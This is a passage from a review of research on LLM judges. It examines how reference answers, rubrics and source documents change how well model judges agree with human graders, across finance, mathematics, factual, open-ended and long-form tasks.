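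The study is a poor guide to current judges. Both models date from 2024, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so many of them were probably bad in ways that people rarely see today. The human ratings are also puzzling. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.967 on average, compared with 0.559 for SummEval's experts rating coherence. Nine people rarely agree this closely on a 100-point scale, and the results depend on the raters having worked independently.

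Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used much stronger judges. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the model judges but only 0.09 among the students. The model judges' correlations with the students' average ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges were reliable but not valid.

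That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and alpha was low mainly because nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s. Averaging such similar scores gives little information about which assessment was better. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.23 for the average of three, so the highest correlation a judge could achieve (the noise ceiling) is 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about 70% of that. The judges' greater agreement with each other also didn't extend to conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08.

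The students and judges all ranked the three prompts in the same order, so they agreed well enough to choose a prompt. However, the test wasn't reference-free, because the students read the court's own assessment before rating and the judges followed the same protocol.

In the largest of the three studies, by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people. When one of the five disagreed with the human label, another disagreed on the same pair 69% of the time, compared with 38% over all pairs. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label was different. Some of these unanimous disagreements may be mistakes by the single annotator. But in 57% of the unanimous disagreements, the judges chose a winner where the annotator saw a tie, which fits their general tendency to avoid ties.

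These five judges came from five different developers, and across all twelve, judges from the same family agreed with each other only slightly more than judges from different families. Combining judges therefore did not improve the score. A majority vote of the best five had a macro-F1 of 48.9 across all criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had 49.4.

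## Controlled experiments on questions with one right answer

Researchers can avoid most of the ambiguity of correlation studies by using questions with one right answer, such as a sum or an accounting question. They can then keep the judge and the responses the same, change only the reference in the prompt, and count how many more verdicts are correct.

### MT-Bench's test on mathematics

Zheng and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind in 2023. GPT-4 compared LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, which made 20 judgements. A judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when prompted to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when the prompt included a reference answer.

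The reference was GPT-4's own answer, written in a separate run without seeing the two responses, so it contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't have worked out. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem on its own but graded it wrongly after reading other models' answers. Even when GPT-4 tried to solve the problem first, it often repeated the exact mistake in the responses. The separate answer presumably helped because the responses couldn't influence it. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be.

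MT-Bench normally gives the judge GPT-4's answers as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found faults in 15 of these references. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A model can therefore lose marks for answering one of these questions better than GPT-4 did.

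### Judging answers to finance questions

Krumdick and colleagues (revised April 2026) also ran a much larger experiment. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, grouped into 80 two-part conversations, and a worked answer to each. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and check.

In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. Under the simplified accounting rule for low-value items, she spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, or $10,500 a year. The nine months of 2023 cost $7,875, but she has paid only $3,000, so the accounts must also show an accrued expense of $4,875. A response that reported only the $3,000 payment would look sensible to a reader who didn't know the rule. A judge without a reference has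 to know the rule and do the arithmetic, while a judge with the worked answer mostly has to compare figures.

Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references. Six models from 2024 each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response using the correct reference, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict, leaving 1,036 for pointwise judging. For pairwise judging, they formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question.

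Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge saw the same responses under five conditions:

- no reference
- its own answer to the question as the reference
- the expert's answer
- a wrong answer, made by editing the expert's answer so that it reached a different result
- a random reference, taken from another question.

People had also graded the judges' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges and the human graders in pairwise judging, split by whether the judge's own answer was correct.

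| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
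| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o failed about 60 of the 200 questions. When it judged responses using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. If it never called a tie, it picked the correct response about 93% of the time on the first group and 58% on the second. Phi-4 did no better than chance on the questions it had failed.

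With expert references, GPT-4o reached 0.83 on the same pairs. It could tell the right response from the wrong one once it had the answer, so these questions are not simply harder to grade. In pointwise judging, its kappa on the questions it had failed also rose, from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with an expert's.

In pairwise judging, using a judge's own answer as the reference raised agreement for all five judges on questions they could answer. This fits the 2023 result, since GPT-4 could presumably solve most of MT-Bench's mathematics questions. On questions a judge couldn't answer, using its own answer didn't help any of the five and may have made some worse. The benefit is less clear in pointwise judging, where agreement on questions the judges could answer rose for three of them and fell for Llama and Phi-4, with all five changes within the margins of error.

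*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study of question answering, similarly reports that models given a reference could accurately judge answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

### A small judge with the answer and a large one without it

Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o without them. With expert references, even the weakest of the five judges did better than every other automatic method in the study, including the word-overlap metrics ROUGE and BLEU and reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. Without references, some judges were only about as good as the word-overlap metrics, although those metrics had the expert's answer to compare with.

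Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with source documents. They tested three judges on claims that people had checked against a document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

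A stronger judge still helps when expert references are available. In the table, GPT-4o and Llama did better with these references than Qwen and Yi, because comparing a long response with a worked solution also takes some skill.

### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

An expert's reference differs from a model's in style as well as in accuracy. To separate the two, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its answers, which people had verified, as references for all five judges. These are the kappas for that set of questions, with margins of 0.06 to 0.08:

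| Reference | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 |
| Random reference from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong answer | 0.21 |

Verified GPT-4o answers worked almost as well as expert answers when used as references, so most of the benefit comes from the reference being correct. A random reference made little difference, but a wrong one was much worse than none. Judges given a wrong reference passed few incorrect responses but rejected many correct ones, as one would expect if they mostly followed the reference.

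Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators at least verify their references, and suggest that having people check a model's answers is enough. This should be cheaper than having experts write every answer, although checking solutions to hard problems also takes expertise. They warn that using a judge's own verified answers as references could increase its bias towards itself.

They measured self-preference in pointwise judging. On average, the judges passed wrong responses more often when they had written them. The gap was especially large with no reference or with the judge's own answer as the reference, and an expert's answer reduced it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* likewise found no significant self-preference when judges had references. Some self-preference on factual questions may therefore arise because the judge repeats its own mistakes. A model that wrongly reports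 Abigail's expense as $3,000 will tend to make the same mistake when it checks the response, whether or not it favours its own style.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of the experts' answers, because the human graders used the same references as the judges. An error in a reference would have misled both and raised their agreement, which could account for some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.61. The problem is small for questions about money and arithmetic, since the answers had gone through several rounds of checking.

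Models have improved greatly since 2024, and the best ones could probably now answer many of the questions that GPT-4o failed. But those questions no longer distinguish between the best models, so developers keep writing harder ones, and judges will keep being given some that they can't answer.

### Why grading without a reference requires solving the problem

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this explanation into a simple model. In the model, a question has $k$ possible answers, one of them right. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability $c$ and otherwise equally likely to be any of the $k-1$ wrong answers. It then passes a response that matches its own answer and fails any other.

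Such a judge passes a right response with probability $c$. It passes a wrong response only if it happened to make the same mistake, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. Chen and colleagues measure how well the judge separates right from wrong responses by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For pass-or-fail verdicts:

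$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and passes the responses that match its answer. On a four-option test, a judge that answers 70% of questions correctly passes 70% of the right responses and 10% of the wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.80. A judge that answers 25% correctly is guessing, and its AUC is 0.50. When responses are free text, two independent wrong answers almost never match, so the AUC approaches $(1+c)/2$, where $c$ is the fraction of questions the judge answers correctly. For the first judge, this is 0.85.

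The formula assumes that the judge and the model under test make unrelated mistakes. If $\rho$ is the probability that the judge's own answer matches the wrong response it is grading, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

A judge that is right 40% of the time on a four-option test, where guessing would get 25%, has an AUC of 0.45 if it shares the model's mistake half the time. That is worse than the 0.5 expected from random verdicts. Chen and colleagues therefore say that a judge must answer questions better than chance to be useful, but that this isn't enough. When they compared judges' scores with known answers, the judges were at chance on research mathematics but usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

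Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limits. Some errors are visible without a full solution, such as a wrong unit or a step that doesn't follow. This may be why GPT-4o and Llama still had kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 without a reference on questions they had failed. The model also assumes that the judge reaches its own answer independently of the response. GPT-4's mistakes on elementary mathematics in 2023 show that this can be false, and that a judge may fail to grade a problem it can solve.

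### Why averages hide the errors

Suppose a judge can correctly answer 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions. It grades 95% of responses correctly on those 90 questions and 55% on the other 10, where it is close to guessing. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%, which seems good enough for most uses.

Suppose developers use this judge to compare two strong models. Both answer the 90 easier questions correctly. Of the ten hard ones, model X gets eight right and model Y gets two, so their true scores are 98 and 92. The judge gives each model 85.5 points for the easier questions. On the hard ones, it gives X 8 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 5.3 points and Y 2 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.45 = 4.7. The reported scores are 90.8 and 90.2, a gap of 0.6 points instead of 6.

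If the judge shares Y's misconceptions on the hard questions instead of guessing, Y could even come out ahead. The judge's overall accuracy would still look high, because it can answer most of the test questions.

The problem gets worse as the models under test improve. Any good judge can recognise a weak model's mistakes, but a strong model's remaining mistakes are on questions that are also difficult for other strong models, including the judge.

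Chen and colleagues identify another way an average can make a judge look better than it is. A judge could give high scores to every response to an easy-looking question and low scores to every response to a hard-looking one, without reading any of the responses. Right responses would still tend to score higher than wrong ones over the whole test. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues compare right and wrong responses only within the same question. Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test does the same, since both responses in a pair answer one question.

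### Judges without a reference tend to be generous

In Chen and colleagues' model, a judge that can't answer a free-text question should reject nearly every response, because its own wrong answer will rarely match. But in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that real judges tended to mark wrong answers as correct when they had no reference. They tested judges in three languages, first measuring what each judge knew about the task, then varying whether the prompt included a reference and where it appeared. In some settings, adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the judges' correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

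The 85% is the largest effect in the study, so we can't infer from it how much a typical judge would change. A judge that changed its verdicts to match a bad reference would also produce a high figure. Kranti and Vajjala compared some of the changed verdicts with human labels and found that they generally agreed, which suggests that most of the changes were corrections. They recommend testing a judge with references on a sample of the task before using it without them.

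Other work also finds that judges are lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. It attributes this to most responses seeming good when a judge sees them in isolation. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes the same leniency in judges of feedback on students' programs.

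A judge that checks whether a response looks reasonable, without solving the problem, would behave this way. It would accept Abigail's $3,000 because the figure appears in the question and the explanation reads well. Such leniency raises every model's score, especially those of models that write plausible wrong answers.

### When a judge overrides the reference

Judging is close to a solved problem when the judge has a correct reference and the answer is simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics questions, used GPT-5 as a judge with the correct answer in its prompt. On the 70,431 responses from which a program could extract a whole number to check, GPT-5 and the program agreed 99.31% of the time. GPT-5 was more lenient than the program in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The program couldn't extract an answer from about a quarter of all responses, and these may have been harder for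 GPT-5 to judge too.

Judges are less dependable when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. In experiments reported in January 2026, researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong name or other entity, and paired it with responses that agreed with either the original or the replacement. For example, they might change the reference for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney. A judge that followed the reference would pass "Sydney" and fail "Canberra". Grading became much less reliable across a wide range of judges because they relied on their own knowledge and disregarded the reference. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

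If a reference mistakenly names Sydney as Australia's capital, a judge that ignores it and relies on its own knowledge gives the right verdict. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges do this with deliberately wrong references, although most of the correct-looking verdicts in that condition came from mistakes, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed. Ignoring the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example when an evaluator supplies a reference because a law changed last month.

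The finance experiment suggests that judges usually accept a correct reference that contradicts their own answer. On questions that GPT-4o and Llama had answered wrongly, expert references raised their pairwise kappas to 0.83 and 0.92. Two differences may explain the contrast with the swapped-name experiment. The experts' references included the full reasoning, which a judge could check, while the swapped names came with none. Models have also read the name of a famous capital many thousands of times, but they have no stored answer for the cost of Abigail's telephones. If so, evaluators should be most careful with short references about well-known facts that have recently changed, and including the reason for the answer should help.

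### When the reference is incomplete

A correct reference can still lead to wrong verdicts if it leaves out other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 624 answers to factual questions, each with a list of accepted answers. An LLM judge that compared the answers with the lists marked 66 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct. Most of the 66 errors occurred where the list was incomplete.

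The labels supplied with the question sets have the same weakness. EVOUNA is a public collection that labels answers by whether they agree with the references. Feng and colleagues drew a new sample of 998 answers from it and had people fact-check 400 of them. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect are correct, while about 4% of those marked correct are wrong. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

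*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance on legal questions with official answers. Its LLM judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's responses. In 10.8% of cases the judge failed a response that the graders accepted, and in 0.9% it passed one that they rejected. It therefore failed 15% of the correct responses and passed about 3% of the incorrect ones. It tended to fail responses that were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required.

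These errors can mislead developers even when they aren't comparing models. Feng and colleagues studied rules that set a system's confidence in its answer, which determines whether it gives the answer. They chose the rules using exact match, which marked 42% of the correct answers in their first test as wrong. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the system's original confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones. In a second test on new questions, judged by people's labels, the rule chosen by exact match had a much smaller disadvantage, which could have been due to chance.

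In Feng and colleagues' remedy, the judge uses the reference first, then outside evidence, then its own knowledge. An answer that matches the reference passes unless it contains a serious factual error. For other answers, the judge reads a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A separate step retrieves these facts using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. If the answer contradicts the reference and the note doesn't resolve the conflict, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

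On the new answers, this method reduced the average error on correct answers to 0.082, from 0.198 for a judge that saw only the references. The average error on wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. The new method therefore has a lower average error overall only if more than about 28% of the answers are correct. Most systems that people would want to use meet that condition, but on a benchmark hard enough that nearly every answer is wrong, the stricter references-only judge would be more accurate.

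## Controlled experiments on open-ended instructions

A response to an accounting question is wrong if it disagrees with a correct reference, but a poem about tacos can differ from a good reference poem in every line and be just as good. On open-ended tasks like this, a reference might still help a judge by supplying a fact, showing how long an answer should be, or drawing attention to a requirement the judge had overlooked. It might also make the judgement worse if the judge penalises responses for differing from the reference. Researchers have also tested this by changing only what the judge reads.

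### Human-written references on eleven kinds of task

In the HREF study of December 2024, Lyu and colleagues ran four judges on 1,752 labelled pairs, with and without human-written reference answers. The annotators had not seen these answers.

Giving the models the reference raised Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with the annotators from 66.2% to 67.9%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 64.8% to 66.4%, and GPT-4's from 59.4% to 62.6%. The smallest Llama's agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8%, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough to use the extra text. Picking the response with the higher ROUGE overlap with the reference reached 60.3% agreement, higher than GPT-4 without a reference.

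These effects are small. When Lyu and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt that all included the reference, Llama 70B's agreement ranged from 65.6% to 68.4%, so the wording mattered at least as much as the reference did.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table gives percentage agreement for the annotators and for Llama 70B, then the percentage-point change from adding the reference for the two GPT-4 models.

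| Task | Annotators | Llama 70B, no reference | Llama 70B, reference | GPT-4 Turbo, change | GPT-4, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied passage | 71.9 | 64.8 | 73.0 | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 74.3 | 66.8 | 73.8 | +0.7 | +3.3 |
| Extraction | 73.8 | 69.7 | 75.6 | +3.1 | +1.5 |
| Classification | 69.8 | 66.0 | 68.1 | +5.6 | +5.4 |
| Generation (poems, letters) | 66.3 | 64.1 | 70.3 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
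| Combining several documents | 62.8 | 63.5 | 66.0 | −2.0 | +4.8 |
| Rewriting | 69.9 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Summarisation | 63.4 | 68.0 | 66.9 | +2.5 | +5.7 |
| Brainstorming | 62.6 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Open questions | 59.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | +1.7 | +4.2 |
| Fact checking | 71.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 | +2.8 | +3.5 |

With only about 160 pairs per task on average, a change of a few points for one judge could be chance, but the pattern across judges is more convincing. All three improved on the four tasks in the top rows, where the instruction largely determines the answer. None improved noticeably on brainstorming, where many different answers are acceptable. Only Llama improved on generation, and neither GPT-4 model did, so there is only weak evidence that a reference poem helps a judge assess other poems.

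On open questions and fact checking, comparing vectors worked better than either form of prompting and was the best method. Lyu and colleagues used RoBERTa, an older language model, to turn each response and the reference into vectors, then picked the response whose vector was closer to the reference's. This agreed with annotators on 60.5% of open questions and 71.5% of fact-checking pairs. However, always picking the shorter response agreed with them on 61.6% of open questions.

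Lyu and colleagues' finished benchmark scores open questions by vector similarity. Although this method had the best measured agreement on that task, it can still rank models implausibly. On open questions, GPT4All-13B-snoozy, an early chatbot, has a win rate of 90.2% against the 405-billion-parameter Llama baseline, while Mistral Large has 58.8%. The chatbot's win rate over all tasks is 9.9%. It probably scores well on open questions because its answers are short, like the human ones.

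Lyu and colleagues also report 69.4% for a composite that uses the best method for each task. They used the same labels to choose the methods and to score the composite, so this figure is somewhat too high.

### What it means to match the human rate

Llama 70B's 67.9% with a reference is slightly higher than the annotators' own rate of 67.0%, and its 66.2% without one was already close.

The gap between such a rate and the best possible score depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose that on every pair each annotator independently picks the more popular response 75% of the time. Annotators would then match the majority of three others on 67% of pairs, while a judge that always picked the popular response would reach 84%. If instead everyone agrees on a third of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, both the annotators and the best possible judge would score 67%. The published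 rate is consistent with both cases.

Agreement between the judge and the annotators also doesn't show whether the verdicts were correct, because the annotators had no reference to check facts against. If both responses contained the same kind of plausible error, a judge that missed it would agree with annotators who missed it too.

### Directions for using the reference

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, suspected that judges gained little from references because their prompts didn't explain how to use them. In their own prompt, they describe the reference as effective and factually correct. They instruct the judge to check facts against the reference, see how the reference satisfies the instruction, compare how closely each response matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it.

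Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged 1,385 pairs from five datasets. GPT-4o wrote the references. Each row of the table gives the judges' average accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Reference | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's | none | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| LLMBar's | judge's own | 84.6 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
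| LLMBar's | GPT-4o's | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| HREF's | none | 84.1 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| HREF's | GPT-4o's | 85.3 | 62.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Shi and colleagues' | none | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Shi and colleagues' | GPT-4o's | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

Adding a reference to the older prompts gained about two points. When the prompt gave explicit directions, adding a reference gained 5.4 points over Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt and 6.8 over the older one from LLMBar. The gain is large on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where one response is polished but answers a different request. A reference that answers the actual request makes the mismatch easy to see.

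On MT-Bench, the most conversational of the five datasets, the reference barely helped. The 76.7% achieved with it is only 0.2 points higher than the result of HREF's prompt without a reference. It is 5.8 points higher than the result of Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt, but mostly because that prompt suits MT-Bench badly, perhaps because it calls for brief answers without explanation.

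The choice of tasks also favours references. Shi and colleagues kept 355 pairs from HREF in five categories: classification, questions about a passage, extraction, generation and rewriting. They left out three of the four categories in which the reference had made Llama 70B worse: brainstorming and open questions, partly because verdicts on them are more subjective, and summarisation, because InstruSum already covers it.

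The weakest judges gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B from 83.4% to 84.6%, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o, using references it had generated itself, rose from 86.8% to 87.6%.

Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt that asks the judge to pick whichever response is more similar to the reference. The 11 open models averaged 77.7% with it, better than with any of the reference-free prompts, but GPT-4o fell to 84.6%. Relying on the reference helped the weaker judges, whereas GPT-4o's own judgement was better than a similarity comparison.

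### Whether the judges were borrowing GPT-4o's knowledge

Because GPT-4o is stronger than all 11 judges, its references may have helped simply by supplying information the judges lacked. That would be useful in practice, but the experiment would then have mostly measured the difference between a weak judge and a strong one. The small gains among the strongest judges fit this explanation.

In the table's one direct test, which used LLMBar's prompt, judges averaged 73.3% with references they wrote themselves and 74.0% with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's knowledge added 0.7 points. However, this prompt makes poor use of any reference, and GPT-4o is the only judge with published results for the fuller directions combined with a self-written reference.

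Another test varied which model wrote the reference, using Shi and colleagues' directions on the four datasets other than HREF. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.0% without a reference, 73.5% with GPT-4o's, and 73.1% with those from Tulu 2 7B, an older model of the same size. Nearly all of Qwen's gain therefore came from having a separate answer to look at, regardless of which model wrote it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with Tulu's, 85.0% with 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo's, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. Mistral Nemo is a much worse judge than Llama, so its knowledge can't easily explain why its answers helped Llama.

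The differences are close to the margin of error, and Llama's results don't fit together well. A gain of 2.4 points on four datasets and 0.3 on all five would mean that the reference lowered Llama's score by about 8 points on the HREF pairs. Borrowing probably explains part of the improvement, and having a concrete example of what the instruction asks for probably explains another part, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

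For strong judges, the benefit of a reference may depend mainly on its quality. Shi and colleagues took 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged with its own references and had an expert correct those references without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five pairs. Because GPT-4o had misjudged all 23, any changed verdict could only raise its accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.6%, which is better evidence because the pairs were not selected for its mistakes. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that human-written references helped every LLM judge more than GPT-4 Turbo's did. ROUGE and vector similarity did better with GPT-4 Turbo's references, presumably because models write similarly to one another.

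If a single reference is too narrow a standard, using several should make judges more accurate. Shi and colleagues had judges compare each pair of responses separately against references from different frontier models, then took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into a single prompt did worse than using one. The gain from voting was small either because judges weren't penalising many good responses for differing from the reference, or because the models' references were too alike to broaden the standard.

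### A reference summary beside the article

Kumar and colleagues found a case in which a correct reference did serious harm. They used FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people labeled each sentence for factual accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 310 summaries for errors under four conditions, and the results cover 320 faulty and 312 correct sentences.

| What the judge read besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
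|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Human-written reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were faulty. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. With both texts in the prompt, the judge behaved much more as it did with the reference alone than with the article alone.

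The false alarms occur when the reference leaves out details that are in the article. Suppose an article about a flood includes the mayor's response, but the reference summary omits it. A summary that mentions the response is accurate, but a judge comparing it with the reference finds no support for that sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this. Two repeat runs gave almost the same scores, but the result comes from one dataset and one judge.

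The same judge benefited from a reference on questions with a single answer. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval, a question-answering dataset, its balanced accuracy was 0.645 without a supporting passage or reference answer, 0.852 with only the passage and 0.919 with only the reference. Adding the reference to the passage raised accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, since a correct answer usually repeats the reference and is easy for the judge to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more of the invented answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

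InstruSum seems to contradict the news result. Its judges also had both an article and a reference summary, but Shi and colleagues' reference raised their accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. A difference between the tasks probably explains this. A pairwise judge has to choose the better summary, so if both depart from the reference, the departures largely cancel out. A judge that marks individual sentences makes no such comparison, so it can mistake each departure for an error. InstruSum's requests are also more specific, which leaves less room for good summaries to differ.

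A judge that isn't given a reference may still score against one of its own. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge flagged 54% of correct HaluEval answers when shown the question and answer, with no passage or reference, but 20% when shown only the answer. They think the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and compare the response with it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

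### Rubrics and references on long outputs

Most of the responses in these experiments are short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, whose outputs average 9,250 tokens, and compared references with rubrics on the same material. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, served as judges. One of them was run both with and without extended reasoning, so the table shows accuracy in percent averaged over eight set-ups.

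| Task | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer of a long solution correct? | 55 | 55 | 82 | 78 |
| Research reports, plain text | 55 | 71 | 63 | 70 |
| Research reports with tables and layout | 42 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
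| Creative writing | 58 | 58 | – | – |

Picking between two outputs at random would score about 50%. Scores can fall below that partly because a tie from the judge counts as wrong unless the experts also rated the two outputs equally.

References raised the average over the first six rows from 52.6% to 58.7%, but most of the gain came from the first row. Over the other five, the average rose only from 52.2% to 54.1%. In the first row, the judge only has to find the final answer and compare it with the reference, however long the solution is. Chen and colleagues had no suitable reference answers for creative writing and didn't test scoring with references there.

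The effect of a reference on judging surveys varied widely between judges. Experts had ranked four surveys on each of 41 topics. With a reference, Qwen3-Max's accuracy on structure rose from 71% to 82%, while Kimi K2.6's fell from 65% to 56% on structure and from 71% to 56% on content. Some of the losses may be due to length rather than poor judgement, because four surveys total about 115,000 tokens even without a reference or rubric, and LongJudgeBench counts a judge as wrong if it runs out of context. This may also be why judges did worse on survey structure with both a reference and a rubric than with either alone.

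Rubrics helped most with research reports. Experts had scored the plain-text ones on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and the others on logical structure, presentation and bias. A rubric lists the qualities that count, which another report on the same subject wouldn't do, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. One user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a protocol Anthropic had recently released. The response mostly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the response 8.85 out of 10, while people gave it 5.37. A correct account of the protocol might have exposed the mistake, but a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" would not have.

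Kumar and colleagues found a similar split in what each input contributes, using 166 answers written from retrieved passages. They varied whether the judge saw the question, the passages and a list of stated requirements, which works much like a rubric. The passages accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point increase in errors found, while the requirements brought the largest drop in false alarms, 3.6 fewer per error-free answer. They did this breakdown only after the prediction they had written down beforehand failed. A general list of possible errors did not have the same effect as the stated requirements. On IFEval, giving the judge 25 types of constraint to look for increased the share of errors found by 7.7 points but raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

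### Whether the annotators saw the reference

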